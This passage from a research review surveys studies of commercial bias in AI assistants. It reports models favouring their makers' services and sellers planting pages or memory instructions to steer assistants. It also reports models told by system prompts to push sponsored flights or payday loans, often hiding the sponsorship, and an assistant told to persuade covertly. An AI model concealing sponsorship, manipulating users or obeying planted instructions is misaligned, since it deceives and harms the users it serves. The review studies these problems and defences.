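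The researchers also fixed the first choice by supplying a first file that used a particular provider. Three models then kept using that provider in 78% of the later files if it was their own maker, and in 50% if it was a competitor. This suggests that the models stick with a provider partly because they follow the existing code and partly because they favor their maker. A programmer can counter that bias by deliberately using a competitor in the first file, though only about half the later files will use it too.

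Catal and colleagues didn't measure the harm from any of this. A program tied to Google may run well for years. The tie becomes a problem if prices rise or the company wants to switch providers, and by then the programmer may not remember that the agent made the choice.

### Asking an AI which AI to use

An assistant has a more direct conflict of interest when someone asks it to recommend an AI model. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with the products' performance on standard tests. Models from all three companies ranked their own company's products too high, by 0.2 positions on average, which is equivalent to moving up one place in one ranking out of five. The effect was largest for OpenAI's models.

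This bias is small, and the estimate of its size depends on whether the tests measure what users need. A model can do well on mathematics problems and still be slow or expensive. But a shift of one place matters when it moves a product from second to first and the user takes only the top suggestion.

In *LLMs Play Favorites*, an informal experiment by Pinkowish, models acting as purchasing assistants chose between four AI vendors whose proposals were identical except for the name. Two OpenAI models picked OpenAI unusually often, even though nobody had told the models who made them. A proposal's position also had a strong effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first or last of the four 70% of the time, when an even spread would give 50%.

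It isn't settled whether a model has to know who made it to favour its maker's services. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that four models favoured their own names, companies and chief executives. The preference vanished when researchers reached the models through developer interfaces, where the models often didn't recognise themselves. But VIBench's direct tests also used developer interfaces, and most of the affiliated models still favoured their makers' services. The two tests may measure different things. A model's praise for "Google" could depend on it identifying with Google, but it can favour Google's services when writing code simply because its training included many examples of such code.

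### Treatments and scientific methods

Software is convenient to study because a program records exactly what the model chose. Advice about medicine or research methods leaves no such record, and these studies barely cover it. Zhang and colleagues mention, citing other work, that models also favour particular providers in finance and health care. In one *Extreme Self-Preference* scenario, a hospital is considering a chatbot for patients, and the model judges how likely the chatbot's errors are to harm them. The researchers swapped which company's AI powered the chatbot and which powered its competitor. This scenario is relevant to buying medical software but doesn't test how models recommend treatments.

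*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rank AI and machine learning above other plausible options when they give advice in areas such as investment, education and careers. A similar bias in scientific advice could lead a researcher to use a complicated machine-learning model where a simple average would do, but the tests on careers and investment can't show whether this happens.

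None of these experiments tested the choice between brand-name and generic drugs, or between a famous statistical test and a more suitable one, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to those choices.

The software experiments offer a way to check. A researcher could keep a patient's description or a dataset the same, change only the names on offer, and compare the assistant's choice with one that specialists had agreed on beforehand. For statistics, the researcher could also record both the test the assistant recommends and the one it runs when given the data, since models asked about programming languages often recommended one and used another.

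## How sellers try to get their products named

Sellers who want an assistant to name their products can change the pages it finds when it searches the web, which is easier than changing what the model learned in training. In *GEO* (2023), Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues named this practice generative engine optimization and tested it on a large scale. Their experiment used GPT-3.5, a model from the early days of AI search, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. But researchers were still using their measures three years later, for example in *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026).

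### Measuring a page's share of an answer

Aggarwal and colleagues took the text of Google's top five results for each of 1,000 test questions. A language model rewrote one of the five pages, and GPT-3.5 then answered the question from all five, citing its sources. Of the nine kinds of rewriting they tested, three added statistics, quotations or citations, one repeated words from the question, and five changed the style, for example by making the text simpler or more authoritative.

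To measure a page's visibility, they counted the words in the sentences that cited it and gave earlier sentences more weight:

visibility = Σ (words in the sentence × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ words in the whole answer

The sum covers only the sentences that cite the page. Suppose an answer has four sentences of 20 words each. A page cited only in the first sentence scores 20 × e^(−1/4) ÷ 80, or about 0.19, while a page cited only in the last scores 20 × e^(−4/4) ÷ 80, or about 0.09. The researchers then scaled the five pages' scores to add up to 100%.

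Unedited pages had an average share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Repeating keywords, an old trick for ranking higher in search engines, lowered it to 17.7%. In a smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, adding quotations increased visibility by 22%.

The pages' shares of visibility always add up to 100%, so when one page gains, others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages, the page that Google had ranked fifth became 115.1% more visible and the top-ranked page became 30.3% less visible. The researchers saw this as a chance for small websites to compete with large ones.

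In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) notes that people often treat the "up to 40%" figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The experiment couldn't show that, because the model already had the page. It also measured how much of an answer cites a page, and an answer can cite a watchmaker's page on battery life without recommending the watch.

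Martinez also points out that the added statistics did not strictly have to be true. In one published example, the model rewriting an article about work added a claim of "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots.

### From clearer facts to hidden instructions

Suppose a small company makes a good running watch that assistants never mention. It could do any of these things, listed roughly from most to least honest:

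- state the watch's weight and battery life clearly and link to an independent test
- call it the ultimate choice for serious runners
- invent a statistic, or praise from a famous coach
- pay for a dozen articles that look independent and all rank the watch first
- hide text in its web page that tells AI models to recommend the watch

Most people would accept the first and reject the last, but researchers disagree about much of what lies between, such as adding quotations from experts. Aggarwal and colleagues include this among the methods they call non-adversarial. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, also classify it as "white-hat", or legitimate, in a scheme based on how much access the writer needs to the model. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, count it as manipulation because the rewriting model invents the experts. They accept changes of style, such as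 more fluent prose, and judge a text by whether it informs a buyer or is written to persuade the model that ranks it.

For Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, the difference is intent. On their definition, a rewrite can be an attack even if every fact in it stays true. They cite Martinez for this distinction, but Martinez proposes four tests that mostly concern the text itself:

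- The facts and qualifications are still true.
- Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The page informs its readers and gives the model no hidden commands.
- The page discloses its commercial purpose and treats competitors fairly.

These tests would allow a real quotation and rule out an invented one. They are also easier to apply, because a search company can check whether a coach said something but can't see why the seller quoted it. Search companies don't reject all such work. Google published a guide in 2026 to optimizing for its AI search features, and *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (2026) lists it among its references.

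### Fifteen methods in one test

Nimase and colleagues compared 15 methods under the same conditions. (Aggarwal and colleagues also called their set of questions GEO-bench, but the two are unrelated.) A model ranked lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and the researchers changed the description of one item at a time, for 729 items in all. They shuffled each list into ten orders and took the item's median rank. The gain is:

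gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (items in the list − 1)

An item that rises from last to first has a gain of 1. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.179 is a rise of about 1.6 places.

Three of the methods add a string of text computed from the ranking model's internal workings. Another has a second model write sales text, try it out on the ranking model, and keep improving the versions that work. Ten methods simply have a model rewrite the description in a certain style. This table shows some of the results with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as the ranker:

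| Change to the description | Average gain | Moved to first place | Flagged by an AI judge | Gain left after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales text refined by trial and error | 0.179 | 24% | 60% | 0.054 |
| Several styles of rewriting combined | 0.125 | 22% | 31% | 0.015 |
| Quotations added | 0.105 | 15% | 76% | 0.007 |
| Statistics added | 0.090 | 10% | 74% | 0.022 |
| More authoritative wording | 0.083 | 9% | 10% | 0.043 |
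| Sales text written in one go | 0.053 | 7% | 15% | 0.030 |
| Computed string (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 10% | 100% | 0.000 |

The judge is another language model, set so that it also flags 6% of unchanged descriptions. The last column adds a filter for promotional words such as "best". Together, the judge and this filter flag 10% of unchanged descriptions.

The computed strings had the smallest effect, even though they needed the most access to the model. Nimase and colleagues tested them with a ranking prompt that wasn't used to create them, and a seller who knew the prompt might get better results. Trial and error produced the largest average gain, but its lead over the combined rewrite wasn't statistically significant. The authoritative rewrites had a smaller effect, but the judge missed nine out of ten of them.

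The strongest methods gained less when GPT-4o-mini was the ranker, and none gained more than 0.099, or about 0.9 places in a list of ten. Every model in the test was small or old by late 2026, so the order of the methods probably matters more than the exact figures.

How researchers measure an effect can matter more than the choice of method. The StealthRank researchers' own published evaluation program scored one set of their texts at 0.25, but the same texts scored 0.05 in the shared test. The two programs worded the request and listed the products differently, among other things, and Nimase and colleagues didn't work out which difference mattered most.

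### Why results conflict

Published results range from large changes in ranking to almost none. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) moved the last item in lists of ten Amazon products to first place 80.3% of the time. Monaco and colleagues, however, found that rewriting a page without changing its facts barely affected its rank.

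Much of this gap comes from what the text contains. Jin and colleagues added long arguments or customer-style reviews explaining why the product beat its rivals, and revised them until the model ranked the product higher. When Yu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that study, used the same method against GPT-4o-mini, 57% of products reached the top three, compared with 17% without it. When they tried Aggarwal's nine rewrites on Amazon products, only 7% to 9% reached the top three, compared with 7.1% with the original text.

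A product's starting position in the list also matters, because models tend to follow the order they are given. Yu and colleagues always put the product last, while Nimase and colleagues shuffled the lists, which may be why added quotations had a clearer effect in their test.

A bigger limitation is that all these experiments hand the model the seller's text. On the real web, an assistant first has to search and then find the page. Martinez writes the chance of a citation as a product:

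P(cited) = P(assistant searches) × P(page found, if it searches) × P(page cited, if found)

Suppose an assistant always searches, finds a certain page half the time, and cites it in 30% of those cases. The page then appears in 15% of answers. If a rewrite raises the 30% to 40% but causes the assistant to find the page only 35% of the time, the page appears in 14% of answers. In an experiment that starts with the page already found, this rewrite would look like a success.

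*SAGEO Arena* (2026), which tested the whole process on 171,003 documents, found something similar. According to Martinez, optimizing only the main text of pages made them about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 search results and 6% less likely to be cited in the answer. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found that older search engine optimization, which moves a page up in the material the model reads, worked much better than most of the new methods. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area it tested showed a significant gain, and the gains shrank as more sellers used the same method.

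Sellers of unknown brands have more difficulty getting them named than sellers of known ones. Martinez describes a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when asked about them by name. When users asked for a suitable product without naming one, ChatGPT mentioned these startups only 3.32% of the time. A startup's main problem is therefore getting mentioned at all, and an experiment that starts with its product on a list of ten doesn't test that.

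Evidence about customers is weaker still. On one website that Martinez discusses, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after the owners optimized some of the pages, but visits to the other pages had already grown 3.5-fold as ChatGPT became more popular. A statistical comparison estimated that the optimization increased visits 1.82-fold, though one of the checks suggested that this could be chance.

### Planted pages that agree with each other

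*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* tested whether dishonest pages can get a particular product recommended. The researchers inserted made-up pages into real search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They then counted how often 13 models recommended the product that the pages promoted:

| What the planted pages did | Average success |
|---|---|
| Hid instructions to the model | 0.3% |
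| Hid false evidence where only a machine would read it | 2.4% |
| Posed as a single authoritative source | 14.2% |
| Posed as several independent sources that agreed | 24.8% |
| Posed as an authority and other pages citing it | 37.2% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, and fake agreement among sources worked best. Adding different sources increased success, but repeating the same source did not. It is sensible to trust several independent reviewers more than one, but the models did not detect that these reviewers weren't independent.

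Across all the methods, the planted pages succeeded in 31.4% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash, 0.8% with GPT-5.4 mini and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiment assumed that the planted pages would reach the search results, so these figures don't measure how often such a campaign would work in practice.

### A paid network in China

In China, some companies sell fake agreement among online sources. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a company that didn't exist from a generative engine optimization (GEO) vendor. They then collected posts from 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms that posted in the same way as the two that had published the articles. They estimate that these accounts published 466,357 promotional articles, mostly for ordinary consumer goods and services. They inferred this total from titles and posting patterns, because only the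 two articles they ordered were certain to be paid for.

These accounts have very few followers (the median was nine on Bilibili, a video site that also carries articles), so their articles depend on search engines and assistants to find them. Many of the articles are ranked lists with the client at the top.

Since June 2024, 188 accounts have published 1,185 articles naming one client, a bicycle maker. Many of the articles rank bicycle makers as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. When Tang and colleagues asked Wenxin, the assistant of the search company Baidu, to rank road-bike brands, it repeated this ranking in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

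Tang and colleagues questioned nine Chinese and American assistants. At least 4.5% of the pages cited in the answers came from the network's accounts. Counting every page that named a client raised the share to 20%, though some of those pages were probably genuine coverage. In another test with eight of the assistants, 52% of answers named the client and 68% named a leading brand in the same category.

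The 52% doesn't show that the articles worked, though it looks high for mostly little-known brands. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without the articles, and clients that published more articles weren't named more often. In an earlier round of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when a page they cited named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. The articles could explain this gap, but a well-regarded brand would also appear in more pages and more answers.

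According to Tang and colleagues, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed in March 2026 how a GEO service had, within days, made major assistants recommend an invented product as the best in its category. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, then began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and one of its bulletins described malicious GEO marketing as data poisoning. Chinese law already required advertising to be identifiable. By that standard, an unlabelled article that promotes a client is covert advertising even if it is accurate.

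Articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50% of the network's promotional posts on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, but the number of active accounts didn't fall. In September, most new articles about the bicycle maker no longer included rankings. Many warned readers that rankings and AI answers could be misleading, then explained the brand's "real" standing.

### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

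Sellers can also target an individual user's assistant. Many assistants save notes about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and use them in later conversations. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages to plant their own notes. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

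If this works, the assistant treats the company's instruction as the user's own preference. The saved note stays until somebody deletes it, so it could affect a recommendation weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button. A planted web page, by contrast, has to turn up in a search each time.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one was a security firm. Some of the free tools for making the buttons were marketed as a "growth hack".

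These numbers count attempts, and Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a manipulated assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attacks on its own assistant, Copilot, no longer work. It also sells security software, so it benefits when companies worry about such attacks. Users can protect themselves by checking where a button leads and deleting any saved notes they don't recognise.

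### Defences and their mistakes

The simplest filters look for unnatural text. They catch garbled computed strings but miss most fluent sales arguments. In Yu and colleagues' tests, such a filter caught only 3% to 5% of these arguments.

Yu and colleagues instead have a language model score each text for five kinds of persuasion:

- appeals to authority
- claims that everyone is buying the product
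- pressure to act quickly
- attacks on competitors
- a story that leads the reader to a verdict

The study's system moves suspicious products to the bottom of the list and records the reason so that sellers can appeal. It caught 89.6% of the invented arguments and 96.2% of the invented reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. The study's byline includes TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the system.

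With a 1.2% error rate, the system would wrongly flag 1,200 listings in a shop with 100,000 honest ones. If the shop also had 100 manipulated listings, the system would catch about 93 of them, so more than nine in ten of the listings it demoted would be honest. Shortening or rewriting every listing before the model reads it also blocks most attacks, but in Yu and colleagues' test this pushed 4% to 4.5% of honest products out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for their system.

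The persuasion test also misses false claims that don't sound like a sales pitch. It flagged only 2.7% of listings with added statistics and 2.1% of those with more authoritative wording. On informational web pages, it caught only half of the invented arguments.

Li and colleagues tested their defence on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They trained a ranking system to place original pages above optimized versions and gave the answering model written guidance on choosing sources. The share of answers that used an optimized page fell from 50.32% to 6.20%, and the answers used slightly more of the other pages. Just telling the models to watch for manipulated sources reduced the share only to 46.98%.

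But the 50.32% includes answers that would have used the page without any optimization. The optimization was also meant to preserve each page's facts, so a system trained to rank optimized pages lower might also lower the ranking of an honest company that had made its page clearer.

An assistant that rejects too much can also hurt honest sellers. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every planted page in the main test. But in a side test on add-ons for AI agents, it rejected OpenClaw, a real agent program, in eight of ten cases where nobody had planted anything. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 instead accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

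Tang and colleagues recommend looking at who publishes the articles as well as what they contain. An assistant could count a group of coordinated pages as one source, and platforms could look for accounts that copy each other's titles or promote the same client on the same day. The researchers sorted accounts by such signs, and a person checked a sample of the results. About one in 13 of the accounts assigned to the network didn't belong to it, and the method missed a similar share of those that did. These signs remained after the changes that followed the March broadcast, while filters looking for ranked lists would have missed more and more of the network's articles.

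## What models do when told to favour a sponsor

Sellers can plant web pages and hope that an assistant finds them, but the company running the assistant can favour a seller more directly by adding a line to the system prompt. Wu and colleagues tested how 23 models responded to such a line in the April 2026 version of their study, which they revised in August. The newest models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, came out in late 2025.

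The tests cover seven conflicts between the company's interests and the user's. An assistant with a sponsor might:

- recommend a sponsored product over a much cheaper one that is otherwise similar
- bring up a sponsored product when the user has asked for a different one
- describe the sponsored product more favourably than the one the user wanted
- leave out the sponsored product's price
- leave out the fact that it is sponsored
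- send the user to a sponsored service for something the assistant can do itself
- recommend a sponsored service that is likely to harm the user

Several of these break Grice's maxims. An offer nobody asked for goes against Quantity, for example, and unsupported praise goes against Quality.

### Two flights to Mumbai

In the main test, the model is the assistant on a flight-booking website, and a customer wants to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model is given two economy flights with similar schedules. The one from a sponsoring airline costs $1,200 to $1,500, and the other costs $500 to $699. At the midpoints of those ranges, the sponsored flight is 2.25 times as expensive.

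The system prompt encouraged the model to favour sponsors but did not require it to. One version read, "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners." It also told the model to give customers helpful advice and support. Two other wordings produced no significant difference in the results.

Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post by the travel blogger Gary Leff on View from the Wing, also lists GPT-5.1 at 50% and Gemini 3 Pro at 37%.

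Where possible, the averages combine immediate answers with answers the model gave after reasoning in writing. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight in at most 2% of trials with reasoning, so its average of 28% implies a rate of about 55% without reasoning.

The researchers also told the models whose interests to serve. Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when told to act only in the customer's best interests, but often still more than that instruction would suggest. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time, even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without reasoning recommended it much less often, even when told to serve only the company. A company that adds a customer-first instruction therefore has to test whether it works on the model it uses.

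### Richer and poorer customers

The prompt also described the customer, for example as a neurosurgeon or a fast-food worker. Models recommended the sponsored flight to customers who seemed well off 64.1% of the time, and to the others 48.6% of the time. Some of the gap may come from the customers' reasons for travelling. The better-off customers were mostly going to see friends, attend a concert or take a holiday, while the others had urgent problems involving family, work or housing.

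Reasoning widened the gap between better-off customers and the others. It raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to better-off customers by an average of 17.5 percentage points. The rate for the others fell by 9 points, which could be due to chance. When Gemini 3 Pro reasoned first, it recommended the sponsored flight to 65% of the better-off customers and at most 8% of the others.

In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn. They then fitted this equation:

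ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β × (cₙ − cₛ) ÷ w + γ × r × cₛ

Here p is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, and the left-hand side is the log-odds. The sponsored flight costs cₛ and the other costs cₙ. The customer has w dollars, and the website earns a share r of the sponsored fare. α is the model's general inclination towards the sponsored flight, and β and γ are its sensitivity to the customer's loss and the company's gain, respectively.

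Suppose the flights cost $1,350 and $600. For a customer with $5,000, the middle term is β × (600 − 1,350) ÷ 5,000, or −0.15β. For a customer with $50,000, it is −0.015β. A 10% commission on the $1,350 flight earns the website $135. The researchers rescaled both terms so that β and γ could be compared.

Most models responded more to the customer's money (β) than to the commission (γ). For Gemini 3 Pro, β was 2.57 and γ was 0.01, while for GPT-5.1 with reasoning they were 0.81 and 0.35. This could reflect either concern for the customer or an attempt to make a sale, since both would lead a model to avoid offering people flights they can't afford.

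On average, models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight 21.4% of the time when the customer could afford only the cheaper one, and 31.5% of the time when the customer could afford neither. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the sponsored flight to 93% of the less well-off customers who could afford neither.

### Interrupting a purchase

In the next test, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked the model to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight in about 88% of trials. The 94% in the study's summary is GPT-5.1's rate for less well-off customers when it reasoned first.

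The sponsored alternative cost about twice as much as the flight the customer had chosen, and the customer hadn't asked for one. The researchers had GPT-4o judge how the models presented it, and found no false statements about prices, journey times or stops. But some models described the sponsored flight more favourably than the customer's choice. Grok 4.1 Fast did so about 95% of the time. The researchers had picked the sponsors at random, so even a model that ignored price should have preferred the sponsored flight no more than half the time.

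Models that brought up the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time on average, mostly because of older models such as GPT-3.5. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus always gave the price. Models left out the sponsorship much more often, 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight above the customer's choice, but it also almost never said that the airline was a sponsor. A customer could easily take a mention without that disclosure as impartial advice.

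### Study services and payday loans

In the last two tests, the system prompt told the model to promote certain companies when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". In one of them, a user wanted help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Every model tried to solve the problem itself, but many also recommended a sponsor.

In the other, the user was short of money, perhaps for rent or a younger brother's insulin. The sponsors were two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at high cost, often to people with poor credit. Nine of the ten models shown in the results suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time.

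These are the April 2026 results for four of the models, averaged across the test conditions:

| Behaviour | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Interrupted a purchase with a sponsored flight | 100% | 88% | 80% | 74% |
| Left out the sponsorship after interrupting | 37% | 89% | 70% | 98% |
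| Promoted a study service | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
| Promoted a payday lender | 60% or more | 60% or more | 60% or more | 0–1% |

(For Claude 4.5 Opus's interruptions, the study's text has lower rates than its table: 28% for less well-off customers and 50% for the others.)

No model did best on every test. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service but usually suggested a payday lender, while Claude 4.5 Opus did the reverse, at lower rates. A good result in one kind of conflict is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well in another.

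### What happened when others repeated the tests

In May 2026, *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues) repeated the tests on 12 models. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had been in the original study. The other ten were models that anyone can download, the newest being Qwen3.6-35B, which came out in April 2026.

Their first attempt went wrong in three ways, which they traced because the results didn't match the published ones:

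- They limited the judge model's output to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. One judge used all of this on its own reasoning and never gave a verdict, so the sponsored flight's rate came out at 4.7% when they expected about 65%.
- Some models returned their answer in a field meant for reasoning. The program saved an empty reply, which made these models seem to interrupt purchases less often.
- The judge could read the model's reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt. It took this as telling the customer, so models seemed to leave out the sponsorship in 3% of cases, compared with about 96% in the original study.

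All three mistakes made the models look more loyal to the user than they were. The original description didn't specify the settings that would have prevented them, and Maier and colleagues argue that researchers should publish their code as well as a description.

With the errors fixed, the broad pattern held. The ten downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, and all ten did so more often for better-off customers. Rates ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. But only three of the 12 models went above 50%, compared with 18 of 23 originally. The choice of judge could explain some of the difference. On the same replies from the ten models, GPT-4o classified 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, while GPT-4o-mini classified 71% that way.

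For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the results of the interrupted purchase can be compared directly. The first column of results is a simple average over the original study's four conditions:

| Result | Original study, April 2026 | Replication, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 brought up the sponsored flight | 81% | 11% |
| GPT-4o brought up the sponsored flight | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 then left out the sponsorship | 87% | 55% |
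| GPT-4o then left out the sponsorship | 42% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 then favoured the sponsored flight | 60% | 64% |
| GPT-4o then favoured the sponsored flight | 38% | 72% |

The replication's later GPT-3.5 percentages are based on only 11 replies, but the small sample doesn't explain the fall from 81% to 11%. OpenAI may have changed the models between the two studies, and judges also disagree about what counts as disclosure. When Maier and colleagues had two models judge the same 1,000 replies from the downloadable models, GPT-4o classified 33% as concealing the sponsorship and gpt-oss-120b classified 5% that way. The exact rates of concealment are therefore less certain than the finding that models often recommend the sponsored flight.

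The replication's main result also matches the original less closely than it appears to. Maier and colleagues obtained an α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 and compared it with the original 0.86. Their figure is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%. The original figure appears to be a probability already, because Wu and colleagues label an almost identical value as a probability in another table. If so, the results differ by about 17 percentage points, not five.

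The finding behind that equation did hold up. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's rate by at most five points in either direction, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points.

The payday-loan result also replicated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted the loans in all 200 trials, and the ten downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. But the replication counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would have counted as promotion. Maier and colleagues estimated the rate of such errors at below 2% after reading 30 replies, which is too few to show that. Even if they found no errors in those 30, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

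Changing the prompt could also undo much of the steering. When the system prompt told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, the share of responses in which it recommended the sponsored flight fell from 45% to 26%. When users asked for a neutral comparison table first, every model almost stopped recommending it.

### Who is responsible

Leff's main objection, on the blog View from the Wing, is that the models only did as they were told. People generally want models to follow instructions, and Leff considers it a good sign for AI safety that these models did. Leff also points out that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that a wealthier traveller might reasonably pay more for a better airline.

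The random choice of sponsors partly answers this, because the sponsor was as likely to be the worse airline as the better one. But Wu and colleagues accept that they measured the user's interest mainly by price and that travellers may also care about timing. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a September study of shopping agents, notes more generally that a model's choice of product doesn't measure how much a person gains from it.

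Obedience to the prompts explains the models' flight recommendations better than their loan recommendations. The loan prompt told the models to promote the sponsors only when they believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. A model that followed this carefully would have looked for cheaper help first, such as asking the landlord for more time. No prompt told the models to keep the sponsorship secret, though the prompts didn't require disclosure either, and Leff notes that the customers didn't ask about it.

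The model's maker and the company using the model both bear some responsibility for these results. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the lenders, while other models given the same instruction usually did, so the difference must come from the models. But GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight less often when the instruction changed. The company running the assistant writes that instruction and can remove it, whereas the user usually can't see it.

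Wu and colleagues conclude that websites, not just the companies that make the models, should be accountable for their chatbots' behaviour. They want each company to prove that its chatbot puts users first. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues for a fiduciary standard, which would oblige AI agents to act in good faith for their users. If companies object that their models are too poorly understood to guarantee this, that is, according to the article, a reason not to deploy the agents at all.

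### Test prompts and real assistants

None of these experiments shows that a commercial assistant has such a system prompt. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ads for Agents* that the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and cite an audit that found ChatGPT's advertisements below the answer, separate from the text the model writes.

Outsiders have little way to check other assistants. *TourMart* (2026), a May study of travel assistants, reports that companies test whether a message leads to more bookings. Such a test does not distinguish a customer who books a better trip from one who books a worse trip with a higher commission. The study found no public measurement of whether any assistant in use leaves travellers better or worse off.

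Later experiments have moved from advice to actions. *AgentDecept* (October 2026), a benchmark for agents that use apps, promises the agent a bonus for achieving what a sponsor wants. Mentioning the sponsor isn't enough to earn the bonus, and the user doesn't know about the arrangement. This puts more pressure on the model than the flight prompts do, so the results wouldn't be directly comparable with results from those prompts.

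Without an instruction to favour sponsors, a "Sponsored" label can make agents less likely to choose a product, as in experiments summarised by Pouryousef and colleagues. Wadi and Ma (2026) found that this reluctance weakened when the system prompt said the agent worked for a booking platform. These findings suggest that models favoured sponsors in the flight test because of the instruction, not because they generally prefer sponsored products.

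The experiments with models also don't measure what customers do with the advice. However, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) found that an assistant's persuasion led more people to choose sponsored books.

Paid content can reach an agent without going through the system prompt. Agents often fetch information from outside services. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 such services, or 0.57%. Many of the advertisements were links that earn the service a commission. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements they collected had an explicit sponsored label. The model receives that label as text and can leave it out of its answer.

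## Whether people notice and resist sponsored recommendations

The flight tests had no real customers. To test how people respond to an assistant that favours sponsors, Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 US residents who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book to receive afterwards from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. A computer randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others, and someone who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

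Participants shopped in one of five ways:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page listed two sponsored books at the top of every ten, without labels.
- **Chat:** an assistant showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and neutral descriptions for all.
- **Persuasion:** the assistant showed books in the same order, but the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones.
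- **Labelled persuasion:** participants also got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them.
- **Hidden persuasion:** the researchers told the assistant to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in people keeping their book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp |
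| Chat | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 pp |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 pp |

Moving from search to chat made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap could easily be due to chance. Telling the same assistant to persuade people added another 34.4 points, so what it wrote about the books mattered far more than the chat format or the sponsored book's place in the list. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) had already found that a GPT-4 assistant could steer people towards a particular product after asking about their preferences.

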